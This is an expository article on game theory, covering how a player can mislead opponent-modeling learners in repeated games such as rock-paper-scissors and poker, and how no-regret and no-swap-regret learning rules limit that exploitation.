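# Deceptive play against opponent-modeling agents, and opponent modeling that withstands it

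## Why an agent that models its opponent can be misled

Opponent modeling means predicting how another player will act from their past moves, and choosing one's own moves to suit the prediction. Game theorists study it mathematically, and computer scientists build it into programs that play poker or compete in simulated worlds. It helps when the other player has habits, but a player who knows that their moves are being used for prediction can choose them to make the prediction wrong. Here, the *modeler* is the agent that builds the prediction and responds to it, the *opponent model* is its estimate of how the opponent acts in each situation, and the *deceiver* is an opponent that chooses its behavior partly to make that estimate wrong. Most exact results about this contest concern small two-player games, and rock-paper-scissors is enough to introduce nearly all the vocabulary.

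### The basic concepts

If a win in rock-paper-scissors scores one point, a loss minus one and a tie zero, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so the game is *zero-sum*. It becomes a *repeated game* when the same two people play it repeatedly and remember the earlier rounds. A player can settle on a single action or use a *mixed strategy*, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities, such as rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

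A *best response* is the strategy that earns the most against a given opponent strategy. Against the half-rock mix, playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25 points a round, and no other strategy earns more. *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2011) defines a Nash equilibrium as one strategy per player, each a best response to the others. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each action with probability one third.

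In two-player zero-sum games, an *equilibrium strategy* also guarantees at least a fixed average payoff, called the *game value*, whatever the opponent does. The game value is zero in rock-paper-scissors because neither side has an advantage, but some games favor one seat. In poker, the dealer has an edge of about 0.1 big blinds per hand, according to lecture slides from Swarthmore College (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand). *Exploitability* measures how far a strategy's average payoff can fall below the game value against the opponent that exploits it best. It is zero for the even mix, 0.25 points per round for the half-rock mix, and one point per round for "always rock."

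In a *general-sum* game the payoffs need not cancel, and both players can gain or lose together. Here is one, with the row player's payoff first in each cell:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Up is better for the row player whichever column the other player picks. A column player who knows this chooses Left, and the row player gets 2. Suppose instead that the row player can announce a strategy in advance and must keep to it. Announcing Down makes Right the column player's best response and earns the row player 3. Announcing a mix that plays Down just over half the time still makes Right the best response, and earns almost 3.5. The best strategy to commit to is the *Stackelberg leader strategy*. The leader wants the other player to predict its strategy correctly.

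### Safe play and profitable play

An equilibrium strategy is safe, but it can give up winnings against a weak opponent. Quanta Magazine (2018) introduces mixed strategies with a player who mixes rock, paper and scissors evenly against an opponent who always plays rock. The even mix wins a third of the rounds, ties a third and loses a third, so it breaks even on average, while paper would win every time. In poker, an equilibrium strategy does profit from many blunders, but it still wins less than a strategy that exploits them. Ganzfried and Sandholm give the example of an opponent who always folds. Always raising does far better against this opponent than any equilibrium strategy, which will sometimes fold its own bad hands.

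Ganzfried and Sandholm also measured the gain from modeling in two-player limit Texas hold'em. Their program played a precomputed approximate equilibrium strategy for the first 1,000 hands of each match while it counted the opponent's actions. It then built a model of the opponent that stayed as close to equilibrium play as the counts allowed, played a best response to it, and revised both every 50 hands. Against an opponent that raised at every opportunity, the equilibrium program alone won 0.791 small bets per hand (a small bet is the fixed bet of the early rounds), and the modeling version won 1.391. Against Dr. Sahbak, an entrant in a 2008 competition for poker programs, the equilibrium program won 0.665 and the modeling version 1.156. Ganzfried and Sandholm chose the competition programs because they had done worst, so these gains are probably close to the most that modeling can add.

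Contests between rock-paper-scissors programs are a similar case. A program that chose its moves uniformly at random would win as often as it lost against any opponent in the long run. The forum post *Rock Paper Scissors is not solved, in practice* reports that the best of its author's programs won 60 to 65 percent of matches against the field, while the top entries won closer to 80 percent. The post describes a constant tension between predicting the opponent and being unpredictable oneself.

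The benefit of predicting an opponent depends on what the opponent is doing. Petran and Edelkamp (2027), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, trained agents to race an opponent for food on small grids where each could see only its surroundings. When training succeeded, agents that predicted where the opponent was heading took 95 to 99.9 percent of an even share against the opponent they had trained with. Agents without the prediction took 77 to 88 percent on the sparser of two maps. Some of the benefit came from steadier training, since on the richer map it persisted even when the experimenters blanked out the predictions during play. The advantage carried over to an unfamiliar forager. In the well-trained cases, it vanished against an adversary that could see everything and followed the learner around. This adversary's destination was the learner itself, which left little to infer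 even though the adversary used no deception.

A deceptive opponent can do more harm than cancel the modeler's advantage. A best response usually plays one action every time. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to a player who always plays rock is to always play paper, which is just as exploitable as always playing rock, and no strategy in the game is more exploitable. If the model is wrong, the modeler has given up its protection against exploitation and gained nothing. In *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (2004), McCracken and Bowling complained that researchers had overlooked this risk and warned that many modelers could do arbitrarily badly against an opponent they could not model.

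An opponent can deliberately trick an exploiter by playing one strategy for a while and then exploiting the exploiter in turn. Ganzfried and Sandholm call this the "get-taught-and-exploited problem", citing Sandholm's own earlier article for the phrase. That article, *Perspectives on multiagent learning* (2007), classifies the aims of multiagent learning research.

Gambling only with past winnings does not make it safe to exploit an opponent. Suppose a player is $50 ahead after 50 of 100 rounds and from then on risks at most $1 a round. Ganzfried and Sandholm pointed out that the $50 may have been luck against an opponent who was playing an equilibrium strategy all along, in which case the player's whole plan can lose money on average. They concluded in 2011 that nobody can exploit an opponent by leaving equilibrium and still guarantee the game value, but this was too strong, and they later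 superseded it themselves. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, report that algorithms with this guarantee have worked in small two-player zero-sum games, typically with the equilibrium strategy known beforehand. Current methods cannot compute an equilibrium strategy for a game as large as no-limit hold'em.

### Ten rocks, then scissors

The worked example uses the standard modeler, which counts the opponent's actions. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) describes the method. The modeler starts each of the opponent's possible actions at the same small count, adds one to an action's count whenever it sees that action, and estimates each action's probability as its share of the total count. It then plays a best response to those estimates. The modeler sees the opponent's actions but not their underlying probabilities, and its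 estimate is guaranteed to approach the opponent's true strategy only if that strategy stays fixed.

This modeler could gather data first, playing the even mix for ten rounds and best-responding to its counts from round eleven. If the deceiver plays rock in all ten rounds, it loses nothing on average, because every action has an expected payoff of zero against an even mix. If each action's count starts at one, the modeler then estimates the probability of rock as 11/13.

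From round eleven the deceiver plays scissors. Paper's score against the record is the number of rocks minus the number of scissors. Rock's score is the number of scissors, because the deceiver has played no paper.

| Round | Rocks and scissors so far | Paper's score | Rock's score | Modeler plays | Deceiver's scissors earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10, 0 | 10 | 0 | paper | 1 |
| 12 | 10, 1 | 9 | 1 | paper | 1 |
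| 13 | 10, 2 | 8 | 2 | paper | 1 |
| 14 | 10, 3 | 7 | 3 | paper | 1 |
| 15 | 10, 4 | 6 | 4 | paper | 1 |
| 16 | 10, 5 | 5 | 5 | paper or rock | 1 or −1 |

Five scissors win five points, and a sixth wins another if the modeler breaks the tie toward paper. After that the modeler plays rock and the trick has run out. (A deceiver that knows the counting rule exactly need not stop there. It can work out each coming move and switch to paper when rock is due, so five points is what this one false impression yields rather than a ceiling.)

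If the modeler instead best-responds from round two, it sees one rock, plays paper, and keeps playing paper. The deceiver then loses nine points over its ten rocks and still wins only five or six with scissors. Call the rounds in which the deceiver creates the false prediction the *teaching phase*. With a teaching phase of *n* rocks, the deceiver loses *n* − 1 points and wins back about half of *n*. A single rock followed by scissors still gains one point, but a long teaching phase loses more than the deceiver wins back.

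How long the deception works also depends on the modeler's memory. If the modeler keeps every observation at full weight, a deceiver that has played rock a hundred times without loss can then win fifty rounds with scissors. A modeler that counts only the last ten rounds would switch to rock after four scissors, however long the deceiver had played rock. Deception is therefore worthwhile when the deceiver loses less while teaching the false pattern than it gains before the modeler corrects itself.

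By that measure the first modeler's waiting was a mistake, but it had a reason to wait, because ten rounds are a small sample. An honest opponent who mixes evenly will show some action six or more times in ten almost a quarter of the time, and a modeler that acts on two or three observations will respond to chance patterns even more often. Waiting gives the modeler better data, but it also lets a deceiver set up a false pattern without being exploited in the meantime.

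In some games, the deceiver loses during the rounds spent misleading the modeler. Ganzfried and Sandholm's poker program has the same two stages as the modeler here, but its first stage lasts 1,000 hands instead of ten rounds. The equilibrium program it starts from won 0.646 small bets per hand from an opponent who always folded. A deceiver who folded every hand in the first stage would be down about 646 small bets when the modeling began, and would need to win nearly a third of a small bet per hand over the remaining 2,000 hands to break even. A deceiver who misled the program more subtly would lose less. Still, deception looks more profitable in rock-paper-scissors than it would in a game like poker, because no action in rock-paper-scissors is a mistake against an even mix.

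### What counts as deception

An agent that models its opponent can lose because it failed to predict that opponent, even if nobody deceived it. Good poker and rock-paper-scissors players, for example, randomize their play. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) treats this as unpredictability rather than deception, even in a poker bluff, which earlier work often took as the model of deception. The paper defines deception as causing a false belief, and for a learner the relevant belief is that past play predicts future play. Its example is the pool shark, who plays badly until somebody agrees to play for money and then plays well.

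Their approach suggests a practical test, which is to ask whether a plan would still work if the player published it. The even mix would, because an opponent can't exploit knowing that the player chooses each action a third of the time. Playing rock ten times and then scissors would not, because a modeler that had read the plan would answer the first scissors with rock. Ahmadi and colleagues apply the same idea when they compare a deceiver's payoff with that of the Stackelberg leader strategy, which is public by definition.

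A player may also change strategy for reasons unrelated to the modeler. The modeler loses the same five points to someone who gets bored with rock after ten rounds and switches to scissors, or to a beginner who switches after noticing that rock keeps losing to paper, as it did to the deceiver. Only the deceiver played rock *in order to* draw out paper. The formal definition ignores this difference in intent. It counts only a fixed and publicly known mixed strategy as non-deceptive, so it classes the improving beginner as deceptive. This hardly matters for calculating how much a modeler can lose, but it matters a lot to anyone trying to infer from the losses that a deceiver is present.

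A model can also be wrong when the opponent never changes strategy. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) lists two ordinary causes: mistaken assumptions about the opponent, and noisy observations, especially over a small sample. In Ganzfried's example of the first, a rock-paper-scissors player considers only three candidate strategies for an opponent who always plays each move with equal probability. None of the candidates is that even mix, so the player grows more and more certain of the nearest one, which plays rock a fifth of the time and paper and scissors two fifths each. The best response to that strategy is to play scissors every round, which breaks even on average against the actual opponent but would lose every round to one who always played rock.

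The poker program made a more expensive mistake six hands after it began to model the opponent that always raises. It held a very weak hand on the final card and had almost no record of how this opponent responded to a raise at that point, because the equilibrium strategy had rarely raised there. It therefore relied on its starting assumption that opponents fold weak hands, and raised. The opponent raised back, as it did with every hand, and the program lost a significant amount even though the opponent was not trying to deceive it.

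Human play is harder to classify. In *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, adults played 300 rounds against one of eight programs, each built to exploit a particular regularity in the person's sequence of moves. When the regularity was simple, people noticed that the program was exploiting them and even exploited it in return, but they failed when the regularity was more complex. A person who beats such a program may have planted a false pattern for it to find, or may only have dropped an old habit and won while the program adjusted. The score alone does not show which.

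## Luring a learner that counts past actions

The deceiver in the ten-rocks example used one false pattern and then stopped. A deceiver that knows the modeler's counting rule can plan the whole match. Ahmadi and colleagues study this situation for *count-based learners*, which choose their next move, or its probabilities, from the number of times the deceiver has played each action, regardless of order. From here on, a *learner* is a modeler that follows a fixed rule for turning past play into its next move.

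The best-known count-based rule is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), also called *follow the leader*. Before each round, the learner scores each of its actions by the total payoff that action would have earned against everything the deceiver has played so far. It then plays the action with the highest score, breaking ties by a fixed order. This is the same as best-responding to the observed frequencies, so the rock-paper-scissors modeler of the previous section was an ERM learner. A limited-memory version computes the scores from the last *m* rounds only. Anyone who knows the payoffs and the record can compute the next move of either version.

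Ahmadi and colleagues measure what a deceiver gains by the *deception bonus*. This is the total payoff of the best possible sequence of actions over *T* rounds, minus what the deceiver would earn over the same rounds from the Stackelberg leader strategy, the best mixed strategy to announce and keep to. In a zero-sum game, the announced strategy earns the game value, so the bonus is everything the deceiver wins above that value.

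### A game worked round by round

One of their examples is almost a zero-sum game. The deceiver's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Learner plays *a* | Learner plays *b* | Learner plays *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deceiver plays *a*** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, tiny |
| **Deceiver plays *b*** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, tiny |

The learner wins if it matches the deceiver's action and loses otherwise. It can also sit out by playing *c*, for a reward so small that it stays negligible even when added up over the whole match. No announced strategy earns the deceiver more than 0. If the deceiver announces a clearly uneven mix, the learner matches the likelier action and the deceiver loses on average. If it announces an even mix, the learner sits out.

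Now let the deceiver alternate *b*, *a*, *b*, *a* without announcing anything. The learner breaks ties in favor of the leftmost column.

| Round | Score of *a* | Score of *b* | Score of *c* | Learner plays | Deceiver plays | Deceiver earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | *a* | *b* | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | tiny | *b* | *a* | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | tiny | *c* | *b* | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | tiny | *b* | *a* | 1 |
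| 5 | 0 | 0 | tiny | *c* | *b* | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | 1 | tiny | *b* | *a* | 1 |

From round 3 on, the pattern repeats, and the deceiver averages about half a point a round. Each *b* it plays while the record is level is a one-round teaching phase. The deceiver loses no points by playing it, because the learner is sitting out that round, and it tips the record toward *b*, so the learner expects another *b*.

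No other sequence does better in the long run. The deceiver wins a point only by playing the action it has played less often, which brings the record closer to even. Once the record is even, the deceiver has to unbalance it before it can win again, and doing so earns nothing after the first round. The learner loses about half a point a round, when it could have lost nothing by playing *c* throughout.

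### How large the bonus can be

A small change to this game removes any upper limit on the bonus. The deceiver gets a third action, also called *c*, which wins a large prize *B* from the learner if the learner is sitting out and is worth nothing to either side otherwise. The deceiver plays *b*, then *a*, then *c*. It earns a point in each of the first two rounds, which leaves the scores of *a* and *b* level, so the learner sits out in round 3 and the deceiver collects *B*. After that loss the learner never sits out again, and the deceiver wins a point in every remaining round because it can compute whether the learner will choose *a* or *b*. Its total is *T* − 1 + *B*. An announced strategy gains almost nothing from the prize, because a learner that knew the strategy would sit out only if the deceiver played *c* extremely rarely.

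In other games, deception offers no bonus because the learner's best action doesn't depend on what it expects the deceiver to do. Suppose one of the learner's actions gives it a reward of 1 and the other gives it 0, whatever the deceiver does. The learner plays the first action every round. Even if the deceiver would get 10 when the learner chose the second, no false prediction will make the learner choose it.

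Nor is it always enough for the deceiver to predict the learner's next move and play a best response to it. Here is a game in which that goes badly:

| | Learner plays *a* | Learner plays *b* |
|---|---|---|
| **Deceiver plays *a*** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Deceiver plays *b*** | 1, slightly over 1 | *B*, 0 |

Playing *b* earns the deceiver more than *a* in every round, so a deceiver that best-responds each time always plays *b*. The learner keeps answering with *a*, and the deceiver gets 1 a round. If the deceiver alternates *a* and *b* instead, the learner plays *b* in every second round, exactly when the deceiver does, and the deceiver collects *B* each time. It gives up a sure point in order to change what the learner does next. (Announcing a mix that plays *b* just under half the time would earn nearly as much, so the shortsighted deceiver loses here by failing to plan ahead and not by failing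 to deceive.)

The preparation can also be very long. Ahmadi and colleagues build a game in which the deceiver earns nothing except in one cell, and the learner chooses that cell's column only when its scores for all other columns are exactly zero. The payoffs the deceiver must cancel against one another are distinct primes. With the primes 11, 13, 17 and 19, the deceiver needs 12,900 rounds of preparation before the one round that earns it anything, even though it has only five actions.

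### Finding the best sequence

A deceiver with three actions has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible sequences for a match of 100 rounds, too many to try. But a count-based learner ignores order, so two histories with the same counts lead to the same future. The deceiver therefore needs to remember only the best total it could have earned on the way to each combination of counts. Write *V*(*c*₁, …, *c*ₖ) for that total, where *cᵢ* is the number of times the deceiver has played action *aᵢ*. Write *f* for the learner's rule and *u* for the deceiver's expected payoff in a single round. Then

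*V*(*c*₁, …, *c*ₖ) = max over *i* with *cᵢ* ≥ 1 of [ *V*(…, *cᵢ* − 1, …) + *u*(*aᵢ*, *f*(…, *cᵢ* − 1, …)) ].

To find the best total for a set of counts, the deceiver considers each action that could have come last and adds what it earned against the learner's reply to the earlier counts to the best total for those earlier counts. The largest sum is the table entry. In the game worked above, playing *b* and then *a* earns 1 and then 1, for a total of 2, while playing *a* and then *b* earns −1 and then 1, for a total of 0. The entry for one of each is therefore 2. The deceiver fills in the table from small counts to large, takes the largest entry whose counts add up to *T*, and traces back the sequence that produced it.

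For 100 rounds, the table has under 177,000 entries if the deceiver has three actions, but about 47 trillion if it has ten. With *k* actions for the deceiver, *n* for the learner and *T* rounds, the running time grows as *k*²*nT*ᵏ. Because the exponent is the deceiver's number of actions, the method is practical only for small games.

Limited memory complicates the calculation because the deceiver must also know which action the learner will forget next. The exact method therefore tracks the last *m* actions in order, and its running time grows as *k*ᵐ⁺²*nT*. With three actions and a memory of 50 rounds, there are about 7 × 10²³ possible sequences.

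For learners with long memories, Ahmadi and colleagues give an approximate method that earns at least half of the best possible total, provided that no payoff is negative. The method divides the match into blocks of *m* rounds. The best sequence earns at least half its total in either the odd-numbered blocks or the even-numbered ones. A learner with a memory of *m* rounds remembers nothing from before the previous block, so the deceiver can use one block to fill the learner's memory, earn its payoff in the next, and repeat the pair. Finding the best pair requires searching only over action counts, about 3.5 million combinations in the example with three actions and 50 rounds.

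A guarantee of half the best total may be no better than honest play. In a matching game where a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, perfect deception of a predictable learner scores 1 a round, and the deceiver would average half of that by tossing a coin. The method often does better than its guarantee.

### When the deceiver knows less

All of this assumes that the deceiver knows the learner's rule. Ahmadi and colleagues also consider a deceiver that knows only a list of candidate rules, each with the same memory length *m*. If every candidate were deterministic, the deceiver could play a history on which two of them disagree, observe the reply, and rule out at least one candidate each time. This doesn't work when learners randomize, because a single reply gives little evidence about which candidate's probabilities produced it.

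The deceiver instead computes the best two-block sequence against each candidate, then uses a standard multi-armed bandit algorithm to choose among these sequences. The algorithm tries them all and gradually concentrates on the one with the highest payoff. This guarantees the deceiver at least half of the best possible total against the true learner, minus a loss that grows with the square root of the product of the number of candidates, *m* and *T*. The loss per round becomes small over a long match.

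The guarantee holds only if the true rule is on the list, the deceiver's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the game includes a blank action that pays both players nothing, so that *m* blanks in a row wipe the learner's memory. It doesn't cover rock-paper-scissors, which has no blank action.

A deceiver may not need to know the payoffs. Blum and Dutz (2024), in *Winning Without Observing Payoffs*, consider a symmetric zero-sum game in which every action beats at least one other and loses to at least one other. The player doesn't know the game's rules and never learns whether it has won a round. It sees only its opponent's actions. The opponent knows the game but chooses its actions by a deterministic rule. Blum and Dutz show how the player can win nearly every round against several such rules, including follow the leader.

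The simplest opponent always plays a best response to the player's previous action. In rock-paper-scissors, the player plays each action once and notes the opponent's reply in the next round. Each reply beats the action before it, so after four rounds the player knows what beats each action. It can also predict the opponent's next action, so it wins every round from round 5 on.

Another opponent commits the gambler's fallacy and guards against whichever action the player has used least, as if that action were overdue. The player spends a few rounds learning the replies it needs, then stops using one action so that it stays the least used. The opponent keeps guarding against that action, and in rock-paper-scissors the player wins every round from the ninth on. Keeping the payoffs secret would not have protected either opponent, because the player could learn from their replies which actions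 beat which.

### Hard in the worst case, profitable on average

Computing the best deception is nevertheless hard in general. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to find a sequence against ERM that comes within any constant factor of the best total, even in zero-sum games. It is also NP-hard to come within an additive error of *T*ᵅ, for any α between 0 and 1.

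Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to set variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. Each clause lists three variable settings and holds if at least one of them is chosen. In the game, the deceiver has a "true" action and a "false" action for each variable, plus an action called Done. The game lasts one round per variable, plus a final round. The payoffs are set so that the learner plays its own Done in the final round only if the deceiver has set every variable exactly once and satisfied every clause. If both play Done in that round, the deceiver wins a prize larger than all other payoffs in the match combined. A near-optimal deceiver must win this prize whenever it can, so finding its sequence of actions means solving the puzzle.

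This hardness result gives a learner little protection. The number of actions in the hard games grows with the puzzle, and for any small fixed number of actions, the table of counts solves the problem quickly. The hard games also depend on one enormous prize, and Ahmadi and colleagues leave open whether zero-sum games stay hard when the payoffs are whole numbers that are small compared with the length of the match. Most importantly, the theorem rules out only a guarantee that the deceiver will do nearly as well as possible in every game, and the deceiver who alternated *b* and *a* took half a point a round without one.

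Ahmadi and colleagues also measured the bonus in random games against ERM. They drew each payoff uniformly between −1 and 1 and ran 500 trials for every combination of game size and match length. In zero-sum games the average bonus was substantial, and over 25 rounds it grew with the number of actions, probably because a larger game is more likely to contain a high-payoff reply to the learner's next action. In general-sum games it was consistently small and stayed roughly flat as actions were added, perhaps because larger games also contain more outcomes that suit both players, which the deceiver can reach by announcing honestly. With three actions, the bonus in both kinds of game rose roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, so the deceiver's advantage per round did not shrink in longer matches.

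In the zero-sum games, the deceiver's profit comes from two sources, which the figures combine. The deceiver steers ERM into mistakes by shaping the record, but because ERM is predictable, it could also earn at least the game value, and usually more, just by playing the best reply to each predicted move. The experiment also used random payoff tables, which real games are not. Still, it shows that deceiving ERM can be profitable without a specially built game.

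### Learning rules that limit the damage

To defend itself, the learner must first randomize its actions. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, shows why every deterministic rule is vulnerable. An adversary who can compute the learner's next action gives that action a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1. The learner earns nothing, although at least one fixed action would have averaged half a point a round or more. In matching pennies, a deceiver who earns 1 for a mismatch can secure only 1/2 a round against a careful opponent. Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026), in *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games*, point out that a deceiver who simulates a deterministic learner earns 1 every round.

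Hartline's argument compares the learner with a fixed action, and this comparison is the standard measure of how well a learner has done. Write *aₜ* for the deceiver's action in round *t*, *bₜ* for the learner's, and *u* now for the learner's payoff. The learner's *external regret* is

max over *b* of Σₜ [ *u*(*aₜ*, *b*) − *u*(*aₜ*, *bₜ*) ],

the amount by which the best single action, played throughout against the same moves, would have beaten what the learner actually did. A *no-regret* learner keeps its expected regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds, whatever the opponent does, so its regret per round shrinks toward zero.

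*Hedge*, also called exponential or multiplicative weights, is a common no-regret rule. It uses the same scores as ERM, but instead of always playing the highest-scoring action, it gives each action a probability that rises exponentially with its score. A small lead therefore shifts the probabilities only a little. Hartline shows that with *k* actions, payoffs that span a range of *h*, and *T* rounds, Hedge's average regret per round is at most 2*h*√(ln *k* / *T*). In rock-paper-scissors, this bound is 0.042 points a round over 10,000 rounds, but 0.42 over 100 rounds, which is too loose to offer much protection. Hedge still exploits weak opponents, but more slowly than ERM. Against a player who always plays rock, it earns at least 0.958 points a round over 10,000 rounds, compared with 1 for always playing paper.

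In a zero-sum game, low regret also limits what a deceiver can win. Suppose the deceiver has played rock 40 percent of the time and paper and scissors 30 percent each. Always playing paper would have earned the learner an average of 0.1 a round, regardless of the order of the deceiver's moves. Whatever the deceiver has played, some fixed action would have earned the learner at least the game's value to the learner. A learner with low regret does nearly as well as that action, so Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, conclude that the deceiver's average winnings per round can exceed the game's value to the deceiver only by an amount that shrinks toward zero as play continues.

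The remaining surplus is small but real. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, explain it with penalty kicks. A goalkeeper leans toward the side the kicker has chosen more often. If one kick to the left makes him dive left 51 percent of the time instead of 50, the kicker shoots right next. She scores slightly more often than she would if he dived each way equally, and her record is even again. She repeats this pair of kicks for as long as they play. With the usual settings for such learning rules, her surplus grows with the square root of the number of rounds. It is on the order of 100 points in 10,000 rounds, or about 0.01 a round.

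Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis find that random errors in the learner's scores do not generally remove the deceiver's surplus, even though such errors might hide the learner's movements. Under their conditions, a deceiver that knows the learner's update rule and its average long-run response can still win an amount that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, if some strategy beats that average response.

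Deceiving a no-regret learner nearly optimally in a zero-sum game is also easy, whereas deceiving ERM is hard. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows that a deceiver who plays a best response to the learner's current probabilities in each round falls short of the best possible total payoff by at most the learner's regret bound. The learner is protected because even an optimal deceiver has little to gain.

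### Why low external regret is not enough

In general-sum games, the deceiver's gain need not come at the learner's expense, so the argument from low regret fails. Deng and colleagues show this with a game in which the learner has three actions. The version below replaces their very small positive payoff with 0.1 to simplify the arithmetic.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
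| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The deceiver wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but it cannot get this by announcing its strategy. If it announces that it will play Bottom more than half the time, the learner answers with Mid and the deceiver gets −2. If it announces that it will play Bottom half the time or less, no reply gives the deceiver more than 0 on average. The Stackelberg value, which is what the best announced strategy earns per round, is therefore 0.

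Now suppose the two play 1,000 rounds, and the deceiver plays Top in the first 500 and Bottom in the rest. An ERM learner is enough to show the trick:

| After round | Left's score | Mid's score | Right's score | Learner then plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Left once more, then Right |
| 750 | −200 | −250 | 0 | Right |
| 999 | −449 | −1 | 0 | Right |

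In the first half, the deceiver plays Top and earns nothing, but this gives Mid a terrible record. After the deceiver switches to Bottom, Left soon loses its small lead and the learner moves to Right. Mid is the best response to Bottom, but its gains take the whole second half to offset its losses against Top. The deceiver earns 2 points in each of about 450 rounds, or about 900 in total.

The learner ends the match with a total of about −1, while the best fixed action in hindsight would have earned 0, so it has done almost perfectly by the standard of external regret. Deng and colleagues prove that the same plan works against every *mean-based* learner, meaning one that rarely plays an action whose past total is well below the highest. Hedge and many other popular no-regret rules are mean-based. With the very small payoff that Deng and colleagues use in place of 0.1, the deceiver earns close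 to 1 point a round in a game where honest play earns 0.

Planning such a deception is hard in general, though evidently not in this game. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that in some general-sum games, no fast method can guarantee a total payoff within a certain fixed loss per round of what the best sequence of actions would earn, unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false. Their proof covers all mean-based rules that are deterministic, meaning that the history fixes the learner's probabilities, and that meet a technical condition on how strictly they avoid inferior actions. Hedge qualifies under suitable settings. The result does not depend on enormous payoffs, because the payoffs in these games stay within fixed limits.

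### Swap regret

The learner in this example went wrong in a recognizable way. In the 449 rounds in which it played Right, Mid would have earned it a point each time. *Swap regret* measures exactly this kind of mistake. It lets the critic replace each of the learner's actions by a different one, using a rule π that says what to play instead of each action:

max over π of Σₜ [ *u*(*aₜ*, π(*bₜ*)) − *u*(*aₜ*, *bₜ*) ].

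Replacing Right with Mid gains 449 points, so the learner's swap regret is at least 449 even though its external regret is about 1. A no-swap-regret learner keeps its swap regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds. Hartline explains that such a learner judges each action by the rounds in which it played that action. When it moves to Right, it compares Right with Mid over only those rounds, so Mid soon looks better, no matter how badly Mid would have done in the first half of the match.

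Deng and colleagues prove that this defense limits the deceiver to at most negligibly more than the Stackelberg value per round in every two-player game with one simultaneous move per round and no private information. If the learner played Right in many rounds, low swap regret means that Right was close to a best response to the mix of actions the deceiver used in those rounds. The deceiver could therefore have announced that mix and received nearly the same payoff, so it earned hardly more than the Stackelberg value in those rounds. The same argument applies to each of the learner's other actions.

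A learner with only two actions gets this protection from low external regret alone, because low external regret then implies low swap regret. A learner with more actions can use Blum and Mansour's construction, which converts any no-regret rule into a no-swap-regret rule.

In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) call a learner non-manipulable if its opponent never gains in the long run by varying strategy over time. In two-player games, the no-regret rules with this property are exactly the no-swap-regret rules, so no weaker guarantee is enough. Fikioris and colleagues report that even low external regret on every stretch of the match fails, although it keeps a long history from masking a switch from Top to Bottom. In a small game with three actions per player, a deceiver earns half a point a round against a learner with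 that guarantee, while the Stackelberg value is only a third of a point.

The protection may take a long time to take effect. Hartline describes a game in which the learner prefers Right to Left by a small margin, say 0.001 a round, while the deceiver earns 1 when the learner plays Left and 0 when it plays Right. A learner that plays Left half the time has a regret of only 0.0005 a round, but the deceiver earns 0.5 a round in a game whose Stackelberg value is 0. The learner's regret has to fall well below the margin before the deceiver's gain disappears.

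Minimizing swap regret stops the deceiver from profiting from the learner's false predictions, but the deceiver can still gain whatever it could have gained by announcing its strategy honestly. In the Up and Down game of the previous section, the row player earned almost 3.5 by committing to a mix, compared with 2 from ordinary play. Deng and colleagues show that, given mild assumptions, it can earn essentially the same against any no-regret learner by playing that mix in every round until the learner comes to expect it.

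Low swap regret is not enough to protect several learners from one deceiver. Collina and colleagues give the example of independent sellers on an online marketplace whose owner tries to manipulate their pricing algorithms. Even if each seller has low swap regret, the owner may still gain by manipulating them together. Some rules prevent this if all the sellers adopt them, but the sellers must then compute an equilibrium in every round. Collina and colleagues prove that no fast method can work for all games unless a standard conjecture is false.

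A learner with a spending limit must choose between spending now and saving for later, so it cannot guarantee low regret against every opponent. Fikioris and colleagues have found an efficient rule for such a learner that still keeps the deceiver from earning more than the corresponding Stackelberg benchmark.

Hartline notes that low swap regret is also no longer sufficient for the guarantee in games with several moves, such as poker, or in *Bayesian games*, where a player has private information about its own preferences or situation. In those games, a learner has to form beliefs about who its opponent is as well as what it will do next.

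## Deceiving an agent that infers its opponent's type, and how it can notice

Some modelers start with a list of possible opponents, called *types*, rather than starting with no information and counting the opponent's actions. Each type is a complete rule for how an opponent would act in any situation, and the modeler uses the opponent's moves to judge which type it faces. This can be much faster than counting, because a few moves may be enough to tell one type from another.

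### A belief that only compares the listed types

The standard method is *Bayesian inference*. The modeler gives each type a starting probability. After every move, it multiplies each type's probability by the chance that this type would have made that move, then rescales the results to sum to one. The updated probabilities are its *posterior*. The modeler then plays whatever has the highest expected reward under this posterior.

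Suppose a modeler in rock-paper-scissors considers two opponent types. The rock type plays rock 80 percent of the time and paper and scissors 10 percent each. The paper type plays paper 80 percent of the time and the other two 10 percent each. The modeler initially gives each type a probability of one half, so it expects scissors one round in ten, and its best response is paper.

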